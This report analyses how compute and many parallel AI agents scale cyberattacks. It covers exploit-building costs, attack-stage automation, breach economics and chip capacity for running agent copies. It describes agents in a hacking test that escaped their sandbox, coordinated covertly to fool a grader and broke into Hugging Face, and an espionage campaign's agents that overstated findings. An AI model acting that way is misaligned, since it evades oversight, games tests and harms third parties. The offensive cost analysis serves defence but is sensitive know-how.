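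On the 16-point browser task, single agents averaged 3.75 points with a standard deviation of 0.75, and teams of ten averaged 5.40 with a standard deviation of 0.92. The model therefore predicts a best score of 5.6 from 100 isolated agents and 6.8 from ten teams, which is 21% higher. The measured advantage was 17%. The higher average from cooperation outweighed the loss from having fewer independent tries, although even the best teams scored less than halfway up the scale.

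Teams can also make up for some of a model's weakness. At equal cost, teams of the small Qwen model did better than five agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the eight tasks compared. An evaluation that tests only single agents could therefore underestimate what a model can do in a team.

### The costs of coordination

Agents that communicate must spend tokens reading and writing messages. If every agent talks to every other, a team of ten has 45 communicating pairs and a team of 100 has 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that this overhead grows with the number of agents and that the returns do not grow as fast. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, isolated agents did better than teams until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. On a set of command-line tasks where agents had no reliable way to check partial progress,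 teams of two did no better than two separate attempts.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent with the same compute depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 experiments, giving each arrangement the same compute. The best kind of team outperformed a single agent by 81% in financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. These patterns are loose, since the statistical model behind them explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

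Evidence is mixed on whether teams of agents do better with a manager. In the financial analysis tests, teams with a central coordinator got the best results. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams with a manager did worse than agents that had no contact with each other on the three tasks they reported. The workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. A manager probably helps when there are separate parts to hand out, and hinders when every agent is working on the whole problem.

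### One long run or several shorter ones

An agent's progress slows over a long run, so it can help to stop and start afresh. *When Agents Slow Down* tested how best to divide 100 million tokens between runs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 on the task of fitting irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. Based on the model's progress in single runs, the paper predicted that an agent should start afresh after about 38 million tokens, which meant three runs.

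Three runs did best. Their rating lead corresponds to about 4.6 wins per loss against one long run and 7.7 against ten short ones. The suggested explanation is that an agent settles on an approach early and then mostly refines it. Three runs gave it three chances to choose a good approach, while ten left each run with too few tokens to develop its approach.

The same compromise would suit an attack that needs a minimum number of tokens per attempt, such as the 30 million in AISI's tests on The Last Ones. An attacker with 100 million tokens could make three attempts with some chance of success, but dividing them among ten attempts would leave each with too few to succeed. The best number of attempts also varies with the model and the task, and an attacker may not know it in advance.

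A team of agents can combine some of the benefits of one long run and several separate ones, because its members start with different ideas and share what works. In one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, teams of five succeeded in 15% of trials, compared with about 8% for the best of five isolated agents. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves never succeeded. But each member still needs enough compute to make discoveries worth sharing. When five agents split one agent's normal allowance of moves, they did worse than a single agent with the full allowance.

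Parallel copies can also save time, which a longer run can't. The saving is rarely proportional to the number of copies. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faster models finished tasks when they could launch helpers. Kimi K2.5 kept the most helpers running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, with a moderate number, saved the most time. The time saved depended on avoiding needless waiting and repeated work.

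Some steps in an attack can't start until others finish. For example, an intruder can't search a machine before getting into it. If an attack would take one copy 20 hours, and five of those hours are spent on steps that must happen one after another, adding any number of copies that work at the same speed can't reduce the total below five hours.

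## Which stages of an attack can be bought with compute?

In January 2026, Heelan predicted that token throughput would replace the number of hackers as the limit on attackers at most stages of an intrusion: building exploits (programs that use a flaw to do something the software should prevent), getting into a network, gaining wider access there and staying in. He was much surer about exploits than about the rest, because building them best fits his conditions for "industrialising" a task, which means making tokens the limit on how much of it an organisation can do.

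An agent must be able to search for a solution and check whether it has succeeded, both without human help. The search requires a place to work, suitable tools and enough skill to learn from failures, and the check must be fast and accurate. Heelan adds that industrialising is easier if the agent can do all this offline, on the attacker's own machines, and use the finished solution on the target later.

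Building exploits meets all of these conditions. An attacker can install a copy of the software, attack it as often as they like, and check each time whether the program does something it normally can't. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek making a similar point, that exploits either work or they don't and an agent will keep trying indefinitely.

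Automatic checking has made a large difference in practice. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, in 2025 people mostly asked chatbots to read code and report flaws, and most of the reports described flaws nobody could reproduce. Results improved once agents could run the software and test their own guesses.

### Heelan's experiment

Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents produced over 40 working exploits across six scenarios with different protections and goals. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four, usually in less than an hour. A run that used its full 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

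GPT-5.2 solved the hardest scenario in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel and puts the true cost nearer $150. The higher figure better reflects what an attacker would pay, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed.

QuickJS has roughly a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. Heelan expects the result to carry over to larger programs, but he accepts that the only way to be certain is to use the tokens to test it. The agents got past the protections through known gaps, as human experts usually do, and found no general way to defeat the protections.

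Heelan asked AI companies to report how many exploits their models could produce using billions of tokens on hard targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published such results, though they tend to give the cost in dollars rather than tokens.

### Searching real software for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the model 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of less than $20,000. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network, and the runs also produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones. To stop the copies from finding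 the same flaws repeatedly, Anthropic told each one to concentrate on a different file.

The same amount of searching achieves much less with a weaker model. Anthropic ran three models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of the program in ten cases. The weaker models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each caused at least 150 basic crashes but never took full control.

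In November 2026 OpenAI published a larger search of the Linux kernel, *A thousand fewer paths to root*. It reports that a single $1.2 million run of OpenAI's system confirmed 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. The cost was about $1,280 per flaw (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). The system had identified 1,724 flaws in all, and its exploits used at least ten previously unknown techniques (Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws*). People were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*).

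These 948 flaws are only useful to an attacker who already has some access to the machine, and that attacker needs just one of them. Whether compute can get an attacker in from outside depends heavily on the target. In April, several thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered protections kept the model from turning any of them into a working remote attack. On FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a flaw and built a working remote exploit within several hours.

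Some flaws are also harder to check automatically. Standard tools can detect when a program uses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. Most were of this kind, and all were genuine. A logic flaw, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, may not cause an error, so someone has to judge what the program was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues could not check logic flaws as reliably as memory flaws.

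The number of flaws an AI reports can overstate the number it has really found. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Serious flaws are also rare for the amount of code searched. OpenAI's Codex Security examined more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

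Anthropic's models find software flaws faster than people can review and fix them, and an attacker doesn't need to wait for either step. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of 629 fixes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that earlier in the year some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

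### What limits the search

Reading more code does not reliably uncover more flaws. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) compared several models in 84 campaigns across 12 targets. The number of distinct flaws found in a campaign had almost no correlation with how many of the target's functions the model inspected (−0.04) and a weak positive correlation with how many times the model ran tests (+0.29). Models often missed flaws in code they had read. Depending on the model, they had inspected 40% to 71% of the functions behind flaws they never reported.

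Using a different model may help more than running the same one again. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security firm Echo ran three models on the same three open-source projects. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential flaws. Only one was found by all three models, and 83% were each found by only one model. This is far less overlap than the models' shared failures on puzzles and exam questions would suggest. It also suggests that all three models missed many flaws.

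Public records reflect the lower cost of searching for flaws, but they don't show faster attacks. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, while the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Perhaps attackers already had enough flaws, and the later stages of an attack were holding them back. But public records include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they could also miss a change in speed.

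### Why a live network is different

Heelan thinks it is harder to industrialise entering a network, moving around in it, staying there and stealing data. At least part of the work has to happen on the victim's systems, where one mistake can end the search.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each action has a chance *s* of completing the current step and a chance *d* of getting the intruder caught, which ends the operation. Any other action changes nothing and the agent tries again. The chance of completing the step before getting caught is then

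$$P = \frac{s}{s + d}$$

The number of actions does not appear in this formula because the agent can keep trying until it either succeeds or gets caught. If *s* is 5% and *d* is 1%, the agent completes the step five times in six, and having more tokens does not change that. An operation with ten such steps would succeed only 16% of the time. Offline, where there is no risk of getting caught, 100 tries at 5% each would complete a step 99% of the time.

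If catching one copy means catching them all, running more copies in the same network would not improve these odds. The attack would only succeed or fail sooner. Finishing sooner does help if the risk of being caught depends on how long the intruder stays rather than on how much it does, for example when the defenders check their logs once a day.

Compute can still help indirectly, because an agent can make fewer mistakes by thinking for longer before each action or practising on a replica of the network. If this halved *d* to 0.5%, the ten-step operation would succeed 39% of the time. An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation it breaches can also start again with another one.

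The table applies Heelan's conditions to each stage of an attack.

| Stage | Can an agent do the work offline? | Can it check success automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Yes, with a copy of the software | Yes for memory errors, less so for logic flaws |
| Building exploits | Yes | Yes |
| Entering | Partly, since the target's set-up may differ from the copy | Usually |
| Moving within the network | Mostly not | Usually |
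| Staying | Mostly not | No, because defenders may be watching in secret |
| Causing the effect | Partly, with a replica of the system | Often for disruption, less so for the value of stolen data |

When Heelan wrote, there was little public evidence about the live stages. The newest models have since completed AISI's hardest simulated network, which suggests they have many of the necessary skills, but no security team was trying to catch them in that test. Heelan suggests watching the legitimate job of keeping large online services running, which has similar risks because one wrong command can delete a company's main database. If companies start selling agents that do this job without supervision, the same models could probably do much of an intruder's work too.

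### Scarce experts and ordinary targets

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most organisations have depended on "attacker scarcity" without realising it. Few people can carry out a sophisticated intrusion, and they choose valuable targets, so a software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from them even if its defences are poor. If models can do the expert work cheaply, such companies lose this protection. Irregular adds that speeding up the steps that need a specialist is enough, even without full automation.

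The same reasoning applies to technical defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect these to become much weaker, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that put up a hard barrier to remain important.

How much protection is lost depends on how much human work remains. Let *E* be the cost of the tokens for one attempt, *l* the hours of human work, *w* the cost of an hour and *p* the chance of success. The average cost of a breach is

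$$C = \frac{E + l w}{p}$$

The table's figures of $100 an hour for an expert and a 5% chance of success are invented. The $50 token cost matches the cost of the successful run in Heelan's hardest scenario.

| Human work per attempt | Token cost per attempt | Total cost per attempt | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | none | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 hours | $50 | $1,050 | $21,000 |
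| 1 hour | $50 | $150 | $3,000 |
| none | $50 | $50 | $1,000 |

Suppose breaching a small company is worth $20,000 to a criminal. The criminal would lose money attacking it by hand and would still lose a little if AI did 90% of the work, but would make a large profit if AI did 99%. The last few hours of human work therefore protect ordinary companies more than their share of the total suggests. With these figures, tokens cost more than human labor only when each attempt needs less than half an hour of human work. Until then, Heelan's prediction that tokens will be the limit does not hold for this attacker.

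The costs fall further if an attacker can reuse a finished exploit on many victims, or if, as seems likely, small companies are easier to breach. Irregular's main evidence is that models now pass tests that used to require an expert, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme. This supports the claim that expertise is becoming cheaper, but it doesn't measure how many more small companies are being attacked.

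### What compute cannot speed up

Many attacks depend on a person doing something, such as opening a message or approving a payment, and using more tokens won't make that person act sooner. Anthropic describes a case in which a criminal broke into a bank customer's email account and made spoof phone calls to try to obtain a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The bank stopped the transfer with help from Mythos Preview. Each person an attacker has to deceive can delay the attack and may also raise the alarm.

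But delays of this kind slow each attack without greatly reducing the number of attacks, so they do little to protect ordinary targets as a group. A human criminal can keep track of only a few conversations at once, while a system of agents can wait for replies from 10,000 people and use almost no tokens until they answer.

Bandwidth limits how quickly an attacker can steal data. Copying 10 terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes just over nine days, even if the attacker uses all of its capacity. Extra copies of the agent would share the same connection. Compute can still shorten the transfer, because agents could read the files inside the network and select the valuable ones. If only 1% of the data were worth taking, the transfer would take a little over two hours.

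An attack on specialist equipment is harder to prepare than one on common software. Anyone can download Linux and practise on it, but an attacker preparing to damage a power station may need the same controllers as the plant and knowledge of how its engineers have set them up. Buying equipment takes money and time, and a simulation may have errors that only appear during the real attack. Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to, because Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program and search it for flaws if the attacker has a copy of the program.

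Human decisions limit both the speed and the number of attacks. A government may want officials to approve each target because a mistake could start a conflict, and a criminal group may want a person to negotiate each ransom. The same few people have to make all of these decisions. If three officials each review four targets a day, the programme can approve at most 12 a day, however many agents are ready. The attacker can remove this limit by letting the agents decide, but then has less control over whom they attack and how much damage they do.

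## What have real operations with many agents shown?

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking one of OpenAI's internal tests of hacking skill. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The intrusion is much better documented than other operations with many agents, because OpenAI published a technical report on it and let outside researchers read the agents' records.

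### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

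Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages in a software service they all used. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way in about five days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

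Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they wrongly believed that a grader would also check their methods, and they looked for ways to fool it. Some hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the grader worked. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran for them.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined the attack, and hundreds dropped their other projects to do so. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, the agents had administrator-level access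 to several of the company's computing clusters. About 700 agents took part in all.

The agents ran commands on 41 production servers, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to hold test problems and solutions, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and the company found its published software clean.

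The agents gained nothing from any of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the real grader didn't check how the agents got their answers, so they could have submitted the ones they already had.

The agents could probably have done far more harm than they did. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira pointed out that the agents set every destructive cloud command to run only as a simulation. In the harm formula, the damage per success, *D*, depends partly on the attacker's goal, which here was to get information about a test. A criminal group with the same access might have deleted data or demanded a ransom. The limited damage is therefore weak evidence about how much harm 700 agents can do.

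### What the extra agents contributed

Two of the roughly 700 agents made the discoveries that gave access to Hugging Face's systems. One found the credentials and the first flaw, and another was the first to run commands on a server. Running the rest still mattered, because nobody could have known beforehand which two would make these discoveries.

It is unclear from the records whether using many agents made a crucial discovery more likely or only faster. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1-in-700 chance of making the discovery, at least one would make it 63% of the time, compared with 10% for a group of 70. If any one of the agents would have made it eventually, one agent would have been enough and the others only saved time.

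The stronger argument that the number of agents mattered is that the group could sacrifice some agents' attempts to help the rest. To learn how the test worked, some agents tried experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, and reported the results to the board. Agents with large token budgets recruited others whose budgets had nearly run out. An agent working alone couldn't run such experiments without risking its only attempt. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. However, most of their examples come from the attempts to cheat on the test and only indirectly concern the break-in.

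The group also had the same coordination problems as teams of agents in experiments. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and complained of duplicated effort. Another agent's programs clogged a channel that others were using, and it ignored their requests to pause. In one case an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. The agents developed conventions to deal with such problems, including personal mailboxes and cryptographic signatures, but the conventions took time and tokens that the agents could have used for the attack.

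The effect of the number of agents is also hard to separate from the effect of the compute each one had. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board, so seven hundred agents with small budgets might have given up or run out of tokens before they found one another. The total number of tokens, *S*, can't be calculated from the agents' messages because the published versions redact the token budgets.

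In an earlier episode, on 4 July, the volume of traffic from OpenAI's agents alone knocked out the internal service they were using to exchange messages. Damage from overload depends fairly directly on how many agents are running and how fast they work, unlike theft, where one agent with the right key can take as much as a hundred agents could.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 kept people in charge of its agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that human operators chose the roughly 30 targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Groups of agents running Anthropic's Claude Code then surveyed the targets in parallel, but they needed a person's approval before attacking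 a network, using stolen credentials or deciding what data to keep.

At times the agents carried out several operations a second. Because they did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the same staff could in principle run an operation five to ten times as large. The real gain could be larger or smaller, because Anthropic does not specify whether the percentage counts tasks, requests or hours. In one of its examples, one to four hours of AI work required two to ten minutes of a person's time, so an operator who did nothing else could supervise 6 to 120 such jobs at once.

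Claude's errors reduced some of this advantage. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, and running more agents would have given them more to check. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although models in 2026 are much more capable than those the group used.

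Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If that means five out of 30, the success rate was 17%, but with so few targets the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 35%. The 17% figure may also understate what the group could have achieved, because Anthropic banned the group's accounts during its ten-day investigation and probably cut some attacks short. Anthropic doesn't report how many agents or tokens the group used, or estimate what the stolen information was worth. The campaign therefore provides a rough value for the number of targets and a very rough one for *p*, but none for the other terms in the formula.

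Later campaigns have not obviously had more targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Models improved greatly in the year between the two campaigns, yet the number of targets stayed in the same range. Perhaps spies are interested in only a few dozen targets at a time. If so, they would use extra compute to go deeper into each target, which would not show up in a count of targets.

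### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Since September 2026, authorities in several countries have reported a surge in attacks. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

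If the centre is right, attackers have mostly increased the scale of their operations rather than the sophistication of each attack. That would be the clearest sign so far that scale alone can raise the threat. But this is an expert assessment, and "a marked rise" can't be put into a formula.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52.

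The regulator counted reports of breaches. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but an organisation that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell whether it was a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent, let alone how many agents there were. The number of reports is also an imperfect measure of the number of attacks, because a single break-in at a supplier could lead many of its customers to file reports.

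Even if AI caused most of the increase, it may not have done so through many agents attacking at once. A model could find a new flaw in widely used software, and criminals could then exploit it everywhere with conventional tools that use no tokens. The breach reports would look much the same either way. The number of agents running during the attacks would then be irrelevant, although the compute used to find the flaw would still matter.

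The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). This is alarming because successful attacks on power or water supplies could do much more damage than the theft of test data. But these campaigns may not have breached their targets, so the warning doesn't show how much harm they did.

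The table sets out what is publicly known about the scale of each case.

| Case | Agents | Duration | Targets | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 | Four and a half days | One company, plus accounts on other services | Commands run on 41 servers; credentials, private code and five customer datasets accessed |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Several groups, number unknown | Some operations lasted days | Roughly 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions |
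| Attacks in autumn 2026 | Unknown | Since September or October | Unknown | 830 breach reports in Japan in 16 days, an unknown share involving AI |

### Why action counts are a poor measure of damage

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the intrusion, dating from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. Forlini reports that most of these actions failed, so the total is a poor measure of how bad the attack was, although it is the figure people quote most often.

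The agents also ran no commands on a Hugging Face server until more than half of the period had passed. Before then, they were mostly setting up a base elsewhere, looking for credentials and testing ways in. One successful action can also matter more than thousands of others. Posting the credentials on the board took an agent very little effort, and much of what followed depended on it. If one of the simulated commands had been a real deletion, the total would still have been 17,600, but the damage could have been far worse.

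The total of 17,600 actions also depends on which records survived. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used as their base. The total works out to only about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents over four and a half days, yet the agents' transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, so the logs must have captured only a small part of what the agents did. Hugging Face also grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, and a company that logged events at that coarser level would have reported about a third as many actions for the same attack.

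A more capable attacker might take fewer actions, because fewer of its attempts would fail. A model that needs 500 actions to break into a network is more dangerous than one that needs 10,000, and harder to notice. Action counts are a rough measure of effort and of how much evidence investigators will have to go through. Better measures of harm would be how many systems the victim had to rebuild, how long its services were down, how many people's data the attackers took and what the recovery cost.

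### The missing comparison

No real incident has shown how much harm the extra copies caused, because none has included a comparison with fewer copies of the same model attacking the same target.

A much reduced group of agents did some of the most serious damage in the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. That afternoon, the remaining agents took more credentials from production servers in four cloud regions, and shortly after midnight on 13 July they downloaded Hugging Face's private source code.

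However, the smaller group reached the source code through Hugging Face's private network, using a key that agents had extracted on the evening of 11 July, when hundreds were still taking part. A few agents were evidently able to exploit access that a large group had gained, but we can't tell from this accident whether a few could have gained it themselves.

The tens of thousands of agents that never joined the message board are a poor control group because they had different work to do. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for help, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what isolated agents with impossible tasks would have done.

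Comparing this autumn with last spring has a similar problem. Attackers probably ran more agents in October than in April, but they also had better models, and AI had found many more software flaws in the meantime. We can't tell from the breach reports how much each of these changes contributed.

The incidents that become public could also make large numbers of agents look more effective than they are. Large campaigns that succeed are hard to miss, but small successful ones may go unnoticed, and large failed ones may not seem worth announcing.

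Researchers could make the comparison by running 7, 70 and 700 copies of one model on the same simulated network and repeating each attack many times. They would need to do this twice, once with the same token budget for every agent and once with the same total for every group, to separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more compute. The controlled team experiments so far have stopped at about 100 agents, and few of them involved breaking into a network. Nobody is likely to repeat the July incident with the original agents, because OpenAI has locked away the research model behind most of it.

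## How many copies could an attacker run, and at what cost?

The number of copies an attacker can run at once depends on how many chips they have and how fast those chips are. If there are *G* chips, each chip processes *r* tokens a second and each agent uses *v* tokens a second, the number of copies is

$$K = \frac{G \times r}{v}$$

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 chips that each process 2,000 tokens a second, or about 173 billion tokens a day in total. AISI limits each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, so the chips could process enough tokens for about 1,700 attempts of that length a day. If each attempt takes a day, an agent uses about 1,160 tokens a second, and the chips can run about 1,700 copies at once.

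### From chips to copies

The invented speed of 2,000 tokens a second is about right for a chatbot but much too low for agents. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, measures how fast chips run DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from China. Its *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports that Nvidia's B200 chip processes 1,600 to 2,700 tokens a second in ordinary chat, if each user gets 30 to 100 tokens a second. The firm's *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports that the newer B300 processes about 72,000 tokens a second on recorded sessions of coding agents, if each agent gets 50 a second.

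Most of the difference comes from the way agents use tokens, though the B300 is also a somewhat better chip. At every step, an agent sends the model its whole history again. The chips have already processed nearly all of it, so the server can store those results and do the full calculation only for the new part. In an example from *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), reloading the stored results for 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, while recalculating them took about 2.5 seconds.

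Quilici and colleagues recorded SemiAnalysis staff using coding agents, and found that the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. A run of 100 million tokens is therefore much less work than it sounds. If every request were like the median one, the run would consist of about 700 requests, and the agent would write only about 310,000 tokens.

The table shows what 1,000 chips could do in a day at each speed.

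| Speed | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens a day | Runs of 100 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2,000 | 173 billion | 1,700 |
| B200, chat at 50 tokens a second per user | 1,600 | 138 billion | 1,400 |
| B300, agents at 50 tokens a second | 72,000 | 6.2 trillion | 62,000 |
| B300, agents at 100 tokens a second | 8,300 | 720 billion | 7,200 |
| B300, agents at 200 tokens a second | 4,400 | 382 billion | 3,800 |

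Doubling each agent's speed from 50 to 100 tokens a second cuts the number of runs per day by 88%, so an attacker who wants to finish before anyone can respond can run far fewer copies. The totals also assume that the chips are never idle and that the attacker sets them up as well as the best of the 175 configurations SemiAnalysis tested. Most attackers would probably get fewer runs from the same chips.

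At 72,000 tokens a second, one chip could support 62 agents that each use 1,160 tokens a second. Direct counts of agents are similar. NVIDIA reports that each of its GB300 chips supported 57.5 agents on Artificial Analysis' benchmark, with each agent getting at least 30 tokens a second on most requests. In a test by Quilici and colleagues, eight B300 chips handled 384 coding sessions at once, or 48 per chip.

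The H200, a chip from the previous generation, can run only 1.4 agents per chip, according to NVIDIA. At these rates, 1,000 GB300s could run more than 50,000 copies, compared with 1,400 on the same number of H200s. Artificial Analysis cautions that its own staff set up the H200 test, while NVIDIA tuned the GB300 itself, so the H200 may have more room for improvement.

### What a run costs

Renting 1,000 B300 chips at the retail price of $4.25 an hour each costs $102,000 a day, or $1.64 for each of the 62,000 runs. SemiAnalysis estimates that the largest cloud companies can own and operate the same chips for $2.26 an hour each, or 87 cents a run.

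Buying tokens from DeepSeek costs about the same as running its model oneself. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a 100-million-token run on DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 at the company's advertised price. Other models cost far more. The V4-Pro run works out to about 1.2 cents per million tokens, which suggests that most of the tokens were repeated input sold at a steep discount.

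| Model | Price of a 100-million-token run | Complete runs for $10,000 | Progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | 117 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | 117 | Less than Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 | 217 | About the same as Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | 8,403 | Less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

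### Why a cheap run may not mean a cheap success

The average cost of a success is the price of a run divided by its chance of success. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, which would cost about $850 at these prices. Ten failures are consistent with any true success rate from zero to 26%. At 26%, a success would cost about $330 on average, but if the rate is zero, more runs would never produce one.

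A run on V4-Pro costs 1/71 as much as a run on Opus 4.5, so V4-Pro produces more successes per dollar on any target where its success rate is more than 1/71 of Opus 4.5's. The lower price doesn't help on targets where V4-Pro can't succeed at all.

AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a 45-fold difference. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, a wider gap than the one between their run prices. But this comparison leaves out every task the cheaper model sometimes fails, and the price of a run is most misleading for those tasks.

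The price of a working exploit would be a more useful figure for an attacker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at a cost of about $1,000 each. At the July price of the older GLM-5.2, $1,000 would pay for almost 22 runs of 100 million tokens. An exploit is only one part of an attack, and any human work on the other parts would add to the cost.

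### More copies or more compute for each

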